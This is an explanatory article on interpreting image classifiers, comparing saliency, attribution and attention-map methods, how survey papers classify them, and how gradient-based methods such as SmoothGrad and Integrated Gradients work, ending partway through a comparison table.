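# Explaining image classifiers: saliency, attribution and attention maps in the survey literature

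## What it means to explain an image classifier's prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "husky" or "sports car". Most are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. People can't tell the reason for a label by reading these numbers, so researchers have developed methods that show the reason by overlaying colour on the parts of the image that mattered. "The parts that mattered" can mean several things, even though the coloured image looks self-explanatory, and a viewer who assumes the wrong meaning will draw the wrong conclusion about the classifier.

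### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one number per class. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, writes the model as a function from an array of height × width × channels to a vector of K numbers, where K is the number of classes. A class's score, or logit, is its number before the classifier converts the outputs into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Explaining a prediction therefore usually means explaining one number. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers usually pick the score of the correct class.

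The layers between the pixel grid and the list of class scores determine whether values inside the network still correspond to places in the image. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter responds more strongly wherever its pattern occurs, and the grid of its responses is called a feature map. Later layers apply more filters to the previous layers' feature maps, and the maps become smaller and more numerous. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ResNet-18 goes from 64 maps of 24 by 24 cells to 512 maps of 3 by 3. It then averages each map to a single number, and a final linear layer turns the 512 averages into ten class scores.

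Until that averaging step, the top-left cell of a feature map still corresponds roughly to the top left of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one of the most popular heatmap methods, uses the last convolutional layers because they hold the most meaningful features that still have a position. The resulting heatmaps are coarse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a hand-sign classifier with a 14 by 14 grid, where each cell covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A grid of that size can pick out a hand but can't trace the edge of a finger.

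Vision transformers keep track of position differently from convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds a learned position code to each one and puts an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights. The network then predicts the label from the final class token alone. A convolutional network combines nearby values in every layer by design, whereas a transformer starts with only the patches and position codes and must learn the rest of the geometry from data.

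The evidence is mixed on whether a patch token still represents its own patch after all this mixing. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared tokens in the final block with patches of the input. Tokens from the interior of the image resembled their own patch most, while the cells of a comparable convolutional network resembled a broad area. The effect was weaker in a transformer that averaged its tokens instead of using a class token, so it also depends on how the network reads out its label. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that position survives through most of the network, but that the last layer blends information from all the tokens. Reading the label off a single patch token still gave the right answer for 75.75% of test images on average, which would be unlikely if each token described only its own patch.

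Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, describe earlier work showing that large models trained for a long time reuse certain patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and that those tokens lose their local content. Anyone who highlights a patch because its token was important is assuming that the token still represents that patch. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) lists the structural assumption behind each of four families of explanation methods and notes that newer transformer variants break these assumptions.

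### What counts as an explanation

For Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, an explanation is any information that helps a user understand why a model decides as it does. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define it more strictly as the collection of input features that contributed to the decision in a given example. With images, the stricter definition leads directly to the heatmap, an image-sized array of scores for how much each location mattered, shown as colours. The literature also uses "saliency map" and "attribution map", which Akhtar treats as synonyms.

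A post-hoc method explains a finished network without changing it, while an intrinsic method is a network design whose own computation yields the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a post-hoc explanation as "an output of the explanation method, not of the model". If a post-hoc heatmap looks odd, the fault may therefore lie in the network or in the method, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. Intrinsic methods do not remove this problem entirely. Akhtar warns that an explainer module trained alongside a network can end up encoding its own behaviour instead of the network's.

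A heatmap also explains only one prediction, which is different from describing the whole model. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises a ship mainly by its wheelhouse in one photograph and by the sails or bow in another. Averaging the heatmaps over all the ships produces a blob in the centre of the frame, which is accurate for the collection but shows almost nothing about how the network recognises any particular ship.

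They instead sorted the heatmaps into clusters. For the horse photographs in a standard dataset, this revealed four distinct ways in which one classifier recognised a horse, only one of which relied on the horse and its rider. Montavon and colleagues describe another way to explain a classifier's general behaviour, which is to search for an artificial input that gives a class the highest possible score. The result gives a general idea of what the network has learned about the class, but doesn't show which features counted in a particular photograph. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, use "semi-local" for a middle level of explanation that covers the images of one class.

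### Sensitivity and contribution

Explaining a prediction can be hard even when the model is small enough to work out by hand, so the size of neural networks is not the only source of difficulty.

To score a class, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weights for a class are (3, −1, 5, 0) and the image's four pixels have the values (2, 1, 0, 1), the score is 6 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 5.

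| Pixel | Value | Weight (sensitivity) | Weight × value (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Which pixel matters most depends on how importance is defined. If it means how much the score would move when a pixel changes slightly, each pixel's importance is its weight, and the third pixel ranks first with 5. If it means how much of the score each pixel supplied, the first pixel ranks first with 6, and the third supplied nothing because its value is zero. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree even though the model is fully transparent.

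Montavon and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a car detector, where sensitivities show what would make an image more or less a car and contributions show what makes it a car. Ancona and colleagues give an example in which a person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment of $100,000 plus 10 times a second investment of $1,000. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final $115,000 came from the first.

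Contributions also depend on the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Multiplying weight by value implicitly uses a baseline of 0 for every pixel. With a baseline of 1, the contributions become weight × (value − 1), which gives (3, 0, −5, 0). They add up to −2, the difference between the image's score of 5 and the score of 7 that the model gives an image made entirely of ones. The third pixel now has the largest effect and counts against the class, although the model and the image are unchanged.

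A linear model's sensitivity to each input is the same for every image, but a neural network's changes from one image to the next, so sensitivity and contribution can't be used even as rough estimates of each other. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example of the nonlinear function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). When both inputs are zero, the output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine term, yet it is sensitive only to x₁.

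*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes from a similar comparison that methods based on plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, are unsuitable for showing what each feature contributed to a prediction. This is correct, but someone who wants to know which small change to an image would flip its label needs sensitivity. The terminology is confusing because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights of a linear model a "global" attribution and the weighted values a "local" one, while Ancona and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

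### Faithful and plausible

Once a quantity has been chosen, a heatmap can still be good or bad in two senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. The paper suggests that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Viewers have little reason to doubt a heatmap that looks convincing, even when it misrepresents the model.

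A heatmap can be faithful and still look absurd, as Lapuschkin's horse classifier shows. For many horse pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where there was no horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a bit of text that people running the benchmark had overlooked for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" prediction, and that pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Someone who judged heatmaps by whether they fell on the animal would have rejected these and missed the classifier's reliance on the tag.

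The opposite error, trusting an unfaithful map because it looks plausible, is harder to catch. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that people find a map more plausible when its important pixels fall inside the object, whatever the network used. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, one method produced compact maps tightly around the fingers and another produced loose ones that spilled past the hand, but the compact maps were less faithful. Masking everything outside the compact region reduced the network's confidence by 97.40% on average, which suggests that it had been using the rest of the hand and some of the surroundings. Heavy masking also produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, so part of that fall may be due to the masking itself. Still, the result fits with a finding from *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence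 for Computer Vision Models* (2023). Maps of where people directed their attention were less faithful to the image classifiers tested than maps computed from the classifiers, which means that the people and the networks had been using different features.

Plausibility is simple to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can disagree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to equal the model, which would make the model unnecessary. A heatmap leaves things out by design, so no test could find it perfectly faithful, and the reasonable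 question is whether it leaves out something its viewer is relying on.

### Where the object is, where the evidence is, what the evidence is

A viewer may take a bright patch on a heatmap to show where the object is, where the classifier's evidence is, or what that evidence consists of. Each reading needs a different kind of check.

An object's location is a fact about the photograph, and a person can mark it by drawing a box. The location of the evidence for a prediction also depends on the network, and it can be far from the object. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts how a competition-winning classifier recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. A heatmap covering the water would accurately show what that classifier used, even though it would be a poor guide to where the boat was. Montavon and colleagues describe work that added up the relevance inside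 and outside the object's box to measure how far a network relied on context.

Saying where the evidence is also requires saying what it is evidence for. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture might matter for telling those two breeds apart but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. They find no consensus in the field on which of these questions a saliency map is supposed to answer. A map may fail to separate even very different classes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reproduces two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Readers are usually shown only the map for the predicted class, and they would probably have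 found the husky map convincing on its own.

It is hardest to tell from a heatmap what the evidence consists of, because each location has a single number that doesn't distinguish between colour, shape and texture. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three faces that a network had sorted into age groups. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes. The researchers traced the decisions through individual channels of the network and found that it had used large irises for the youngest label, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the middle one, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest.

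Their example of the northern flicker, a woodpecker, is more troubling. The ordinary heatmap would mislead a viewer into thinking the network recognised the bird by its head. It marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but the channel analysis found that the most relevant single feature was a dotted texture on the torso. Both findings can be true, since several features overlap on the head and their scores add up there.

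One of the two main hypotheses of *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) is that attribution methods leave people to guess what kind of feature the model responded to, and that people may guess wrong. *ConEx* (2026) tries to address the same problem by attaching recognisable concepts to the highlighted regions, though so far it has a complete spatial method only for convolutional networks.

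## How survey papers classify the methods

Survey papers rarely group explanation methods in the same way. Some group them by how they compute a result, and others by what the user sees, what the user wanted to know, or what the method assumes. Two surveys can therefore put the same method in different categories even if they describe how it works in the same way.

Five methods with very different designs make the schemes easier to compare:

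- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at many steps between a baseline and the image.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides parts of the image at random and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers.
- Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights together from layer to layer.
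- ProtoPNet is itself a classifier, which compares parts of the image with example patches from its training.

One of the clearest disagreements among the surveys is over how to classify a sixth method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed.

### Sorting by how a method works

Ras and colleagues, in their guide for newcomers, divide the methods into visualisation, distillation and intrinsic methods. Visualisation methods highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output. Distillation methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the network, and people then study the simpler model. They further divide visualisation methods into backpropagation methods, which send a signal back from the output, and perturbation methods, which alter the input and compare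 the results. They class both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients as backpropagation methods.

The categories overlap because "visualisation" describes what the user sees, "distillation" describes a technique, and "intrinsic" describes a kind of network. LIME, for example, is a distillation method because it fits a simple model to a network's predictions on altered versions of an image. It also counts as visualisation because its result is an image with some regions highlighted.

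Akhtar first separates ante-hoc (intrinsic) methods from post-hoc methods. Ante-hoc methods include entirely new network designs and ordinary networks with an added explanatory part, such as ProtoPNet's prototype layer.

Akhtar then divides post-hoc methods by how they use the network. Model-agnostic methods such as LIME use only its inputs and outputs. Activation-based methods use its internal activations, and backpropagation-based methods carry the gradient back to the pixels. Someone who can query a classifier but can't access its internals can therefore use only the model-agnostic methods.

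Akhtar's criterion also places Grad-CAM under activations, although "Grad" stands for "gradient", because the method's gradients stop at an internal layer. Akhtar puts LRP there too, because it uses the activations of many layers to divide up the score. Ras and colleagues put both methods under backpropagation, because both send a signal backwards from the output.

Methods from different groups can return identical maps, though, so the boundary between the two groups is not deep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) restates a result by Ancona and colleagues about simple networks whose units turn negative values into zero and have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). In such a network, one common version of LRP gives each pixel its gradient times its value. Akhtar would count that product as backpropagation because it needs the gradient at the pixels.

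### Several labels for each method

Wan and colleagues label each method on four dimensions instead of assigning it to a single family. A method can have several labels on the same dimension.

| Dimension | What it records | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the explanation is part of the network's design | Passive (post-hoc), active (intrinsic) |
| Object | What the explanation covers | Local (one image), semi-local (a class or concept), global (the whole model) |
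| Presentation | What the user sees | Scalar, attention, structured representation, semantic unit, exemplar |
| Methodology | How the method reaches the explanation | Association, intervention, counterfactual |

Grad-CAM is passive and local, with "attention" as its presentation and "association" as its methodology. ProtoPNet is active. It deals with both single patches and concepts that many images share, and it shows the user similarity scores and example patches.

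The methodology labels are the least dependable. They come from the "ladder of causation", which ranks observing a correlation (association) below making a change (intervention), and both below working out what would have happened otherwise (counterfactuals). Wan and colleagues link intervention with active methods, yet they put ProtoPNet, an active method, under association. They put Network Dissection under intervention, although it only measures how well the units of a trained network match labelled concepts. A method labelled "intervention" therefore may not involve changing something and observing the effect.

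Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, sort the methods into four groups and pair three of them with a question. For saliency maps, the question is "Where does the model look?" For concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the label, it is "What is the model thinking?" For prototype methods such as ProtoPNet, it is "What case does this data resemble?" The remaining group, hybrids, combines approaches.

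Whether a method counts as a hybrid depends on which components a classification scheme treats as separate. Nguyen and colleagues classify TCAV, which uses gradients to measure how strongly a concept such as stripes affects a class, as a hybrid because it combines concepts with gradients. They classify Grad-CAM as an ordinary saliency method, although it combines gradients with activations, which Akhtar uses to define two different groups.

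### Sorting by the user's question

Elisha and colleagues classify methods by two properties of the question asked by the person looking at the map. The first is whether the question is pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second, which applies to both types, is whether the question concerns a narrow class such as huskies or a broad group such as dogs.

Since most methods explain a single number, changing the question only requires changing the number. For a contrastive question, Elisha and colleagues subtract the alternative's score from the score of the class and explain the difference. For a group, they add up the scores of its members. Suppose, as an invented example, that a simple classifier adds up points from three parts of a photograph and that husky and shih-tzu are the only dogs it knows:

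| Part | Points for husky | Points for shih-tzu | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Legs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The legs rank second in the answer to "why husky?", do not appear in the comparison with the shih-tzu, and rank first in the answer to "why dog?" All three answers are correct. In normal use, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients answer only the pointwise question about a single class.

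The recipe works less well for comparing one class with the rest of its group, because Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other scores. One of their groups contains sports cars and nine other types of car. A feature that adds 4 points to the sports car's score and 1 point to each of the others would get 4 − 9 = −5, even though it favours the sports car over each of them. Subtracting the average of the other scores would give 4 − 1 = 3.

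Elisha and colleagues also tested adapted versions of well-known methods by blacking out the highlighted pixels and tracking the class probabilities. For contrasts between two classes, using the ResNet-50 network and ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.64 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. The best score, 25.07, went to Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the four researchers had helped create. That method came only third on an older contrastive score. The researchers took this as a sign that the older score was flawed, but it could equally mean that the new scores are biased towards their method. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method is best, but the classification of questions doesn't depend on it.

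### Sorting by mathematical assumptions

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices, which users often make without noticing:

- The value function defines the model's output when only some features are present. One version fills in the missing features from reference images, and another averages over images that share the visible features.
- The reference is the baseline.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the image, for methods that add up gradients along the way.
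- The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the image a method tries.
- The conservation rule determines which quantity a method passes back through the layers while keeping its total the same.

They show the effect of these choices with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) follows a straight path and gives each input half the credit. If the path instead raises the first input to 1 before the second one moves, the output stays at 0 until the second input rises, so the second input gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey get the same result by keeping the path straight and moving the baseline to (1, 0).

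They conclude that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The example supports this conclusion, since the credits changed while the model and its prediction stayed the same.

The five choices suit Integrated Gradients, LIME and LRP, but not Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey include Grad-CAM among the gradient methods but don't list it as an example for any of the five choices. Every Grad-CAM user has to choose a layer of the network, which isn't one of the five. Sarpong and Commey also take the score to be explained as given, whereas Elisha and colleagues vary it. The two schemes are compatible because Elisha and colleagues describe which score is explained, while Sarpong and Commey describe how it is divided up.

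Sarpong and Commey turn their scheme into a checklist of ten items for papers to report:

| Part of the checklist | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; the unit of attribution and any smoothing or recolouring of the map; the baseline |
| The method | The value function or perturbation distribution; the path or sampling plan; the mathematical properties that hold or fail; the approximation error and random seeds |
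| The evidence | A check that the map depends on what the network learned; scores for faithfulness and stability; known failures that apply |

The sample entry for Integrated Gradients in Sarpong and Commey's proposed checklist specifies a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline and a path of 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. Another researcher could repeat the calculation from these details, but not from a heatmap alone. The checklist is not an agreed standard in the field.

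### Five methods in six schemes

In the table below, italics mark a placement that follows from a survey's definitions, and "gap" marks a method with no clear place in the scheme.

| Survey | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Attention rollout | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ras and colleagues | Visualisation: backpropagation | Visualisation: backpropagation | *Distillation* | *Visualisation, but neither subtype* | *Intrinsic* |
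| Akhtar | Post-hoc: activations | Post-hoc: backpropagation | Post-hoc: model-agnostic | Gap | Ante-hoc: added internal part |
| Wan and colleagues | Passive, local, attention, association | Passive, local, attention, association | *Passive, local, attention, counterfactual* | *Passive, local, attention, association* | Active, local and semi-local, scalar and exemplar, association |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Saliency map | Saliency map | Gap (only a check within a hybrid) | Saliency map | Prototype |
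| Elisha and colleagues | Pointwise, one class | Pointwise, one class | *Pointwise, one class* | Gap (tested in adapted form) | Gap |
| Sarpong and Commey | Gradient family, but none of the five choices | Reference and path | Perturbation distribution | Gap (discussed, but none of the five choices) | Gap (outside their scope) |

The surveys agree most about ProtoPNet, which they separate from the other four methods whenever their scheme can include it. Wan and colleagues call the division between passive and active methods the most widely accepted in the field. The surveys disagree more about where to place LIME because it alters the image, fits a second model and needs no access to the network, and different surveys classify it by different ones of these properties.

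The surveys' coverage of attention rollout has the most gaps. Akhtar gives transformers little space and doesn't name rollout. A more basic problem for Elisha and colleagues is that rollout combines attention weights without using any class score, so it gives an image the same map for "husky" as for "shih-tzu" and can't explain either class. They tested a version that adds gradients. Nguyen and colleagues still group rollout with Grad-CAM because both produce heatmaps.

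### Where localisation fits

Localisation is most prominent in the survey by Wan and colleagues, who describe two main approaches to explaining visual recognition. "Localization interpretability" divides the image into regions and shows which ones contributed to the decision. "Semantic interpretability" divides the label into concepts, for example breaking "sparrow" down into a beak shape and a feather colour. They use the same two categories to sort the scores researchers use to judge explanations.

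Akhtar treats localisation as a test measure of how well a map's high scores fall on an object that a person has outlined. Akhtar warns that such tests don't measure fidelity to the model. A method that always favoured the foreground would score well on them, regardless of what the network had used.

The deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and records how much the class probability falls, shows how much these two meanings differ. Wan and colleagues list it as a localisation metric because it checks whether the highlighted regions mattered to the model. Akhtar gives it four stars for fidelity but only one for localisation because it involves no outline of the object. A claim of "good localisation" could therefore mean that a map highlights the pixels the model used or that it highlights the object, and readers have to look up the test to know which.

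Localisation is less central in the other surveys. Ras and colleagues treat heatmaps as the natural form of explanation for image data. Nguyen and colleagues associate saliency maps with the question "where" and list localisation scores for both saliency and prototype methods. Elisha and colleagues use a map for every question, so location doesn't distinguish types of explanation. Sarpong and Commey treat localisation as a score that mixes plausibility with faithfulness, and omit it from the scores their checklist recommends.

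### Four meanings of "attention"

Wan and colleagues use "attention" for any mask that shows how important each region was. In this sense, Grad-CAM produces an attention map even for a convolutional network with no attention weights.

In research on transformers, "attention" usually means the attention weights, which attention rollout combines. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so a map of the weights is not necessarily an attribution.

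Researchers also use "attention" for a module that they train as part of a network. Akhtar describes a classifier whose final stage is an attention module with a meaningful internal representation. Wan and colleagues describe a transformer with an added "interpreter", which learns to imitate the main predictor and supplies an attention map. The map directly describes the interpreter, and it describes the predictor only as well as the interpreter imitates it.

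None of the six schemes has a category for human attention, meaning where people look or what they consider relevant. The question "Where does the model look?" can blur the difference between human attention and what a heatmap shows. A classifier has no gaze because it receives every pixel at once, and a bright region on its heatmap marks influence on a score.

### What a survey can establish

A survey can establish which methods researchers have proposed, but only among the papers its writers chose to cover. Ras and colleagues cover "foundational" methods, meaning those that people often use or that introduced an idea later work builds on. Akhtar covers influential early work and recent papers from leading venues, and only for natural images. Nguyen and colleagues choose four "representative" approaches. These are reasonable judgements of importance, but a method's absence from such a survey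 is weak evidence that it doesn't exist or doesn't work.

Sarpong and Commey describe their selection in more detail. They searched between January and April 2025 for work published through 2024, added one paper from 2025, and ended with 105 works. Their 2026 survey therefore covers almost nothing newer than 2024. One of their searches paired the names of well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME, with words such as "axiom" and "completeness". This search is good for finding mathematical papers about known methods, but it can easily miss unfamiliar methods.

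Surveys also help clarify vocabulary. Akhtar found three papers using "continuity", "sensitivity" and "consistency" for the same property, that a small change to the image shouldn't change the explanation much. The surveys themselves use "completeness" in two senses. Sarpong and Commey use it to mean that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Wan and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour an explanation captures, so a method can be complete in the first sense and still leave out much of that behaviour.

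Sarpong and Commey compared their survey with ten earlier ones and found that none had a reporting checklist or a table of methods by mathematical property. This supports their claim to have added something, but they chose the points of comparison, and the ten don't include the surveys by Akhtar or by Ras and colleagues. Surveys also disagree about who introduced the deletion and insertion tests. Nguyen and colleagues credit Fong and Vedaldi, while Akhtar, like Sarpong and Commey, credits Petsiuk and colleagues.

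Classifying a method can't show whether its maps are right, and Sarpong and Commey state that their taxonomy is not an empirical ranking. For example, Akhtar lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, with the other gradient methods. Elisha and colleagues name it beside Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients as a popular pointwise method. Neither classification reflects an experiment, reported by Sarpong and Commey, in which guided backpropagation still produced similar-looking maps after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers.

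## Gradients and backpropagated relevance

Training a neural network requires calculating how its output would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. The standard algorithm for this, backpropagation, works from the output back through the layers, and it can continue past the first layer to the pixels. Many heatmap methods send some quantity back along this route. They differ in what they send and how they divide it, and most were designed to fix a fault in an earlier method.

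### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but very close to one particular image it behaves like a linear model. The weights of that local model are the gradient of the class score S:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

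One way to draw a saliency map is to take the absolute value of the class score's gradient for red, green and blue at each pixel and keep the largest of the three. This takes one backward pass. Because the map is made from gradients, it shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.

In practice these maps look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph in steps too small for a person to see. The network gave the correct label at every step, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked varied widely. Most of these networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The class score is therefore made up of many small linear pieces, and the gradient jumps at every border between them. Smilkov and colleagues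 also allowed that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision.

The other fault is saturation. Suppose x measures how strongly a feature is present and the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect, yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the feature disappeared. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a version with two inputs, where the output levels off once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so a method that hides one feature at a time would also miss their contribution.

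### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to find what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. The deconvnet keeps that unit's activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. Max-pooling in the original network keeps only the largest value in each small region, and the deconvnet puts that value back in its recorded position. It then sets negative values to zero and applies flipped versions of the layer's filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches the gradient except at the ReLUs.

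The gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the image. The deconvnet disregards that input and passes the signal on only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both to be positive:

| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
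|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, and the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp images with or without pooling, though Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that its output is not a true gradient.

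Both methods produce sharp maps, but they discard negative signals, so neither can identify evidence against a class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Saturation also remains a problem in guided backpropagation, because a ReLU that is off still blocks the signal. When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some photographs but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background. It was also the weakest at separating two objects in one picture, such as a cat and a dog. This is a serious defect when a map is meant to explain why the network chose one label over the other, and the sharpness of the maps makes it easy to overlook.

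### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's own value turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as an approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They found the resulting maps much better than plain gradients. Some of the improvement may come from the image itself, though. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

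A pixel with the value zero can never appear on the map. If zero stands for black, the map will not show a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The meaning of zero depends on how the programmer prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from theirs, so in such a network pixels of average colour disappear from the map.

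Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve the saturation problem either, because the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. The product can also change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10, which switches on only when its input passes 10. Just above 10, the output is barely more than zero, but gradient times input assigns the input slightly more than 10. The bias contributes the offsetting −10, but the map omits it because it doesn't correspond to any pixel.

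### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad deals with the noise directly. It adds random noise to the image, calculates the map M, repeats this n times and averages:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The same averaging works with any other gradient-based map. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they judged this by eye, and people could prefer a smoother map even if it was no more faithful.

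*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on a vision transformer, and the results suggest that SmoothGrad improves more than the map's appearance. On a version of the deletion test in which lower scores are better, SmoothGrad scored 7.02 and the plain gradient 8.08. SmoothGrad also placed more of its map on the labelled object.

It is less clear why averaging helps. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) rewrites SmoothGrad's average as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. Where the series is valid, it equals the same average, so it doesn't conflict with the original account, in which the average runs over many small linear pieces. The original account fits ReLU networks better, because their higher derivatives are zero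 wherever they exist, and the series would therefore predict that averaging has no effect.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example of min(x, 1) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have to lower x by five standard deviations to reach the sloping part of the function.

### Integrated Gradients

A way past the flat region is to start from a point before it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, chose a baseline image x′, moved in a straight line from it to the actual image x, and added up the gradients along the way:

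IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1), and the factor in front is the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline. For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

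| Method | Attribution for min(x, 1) at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
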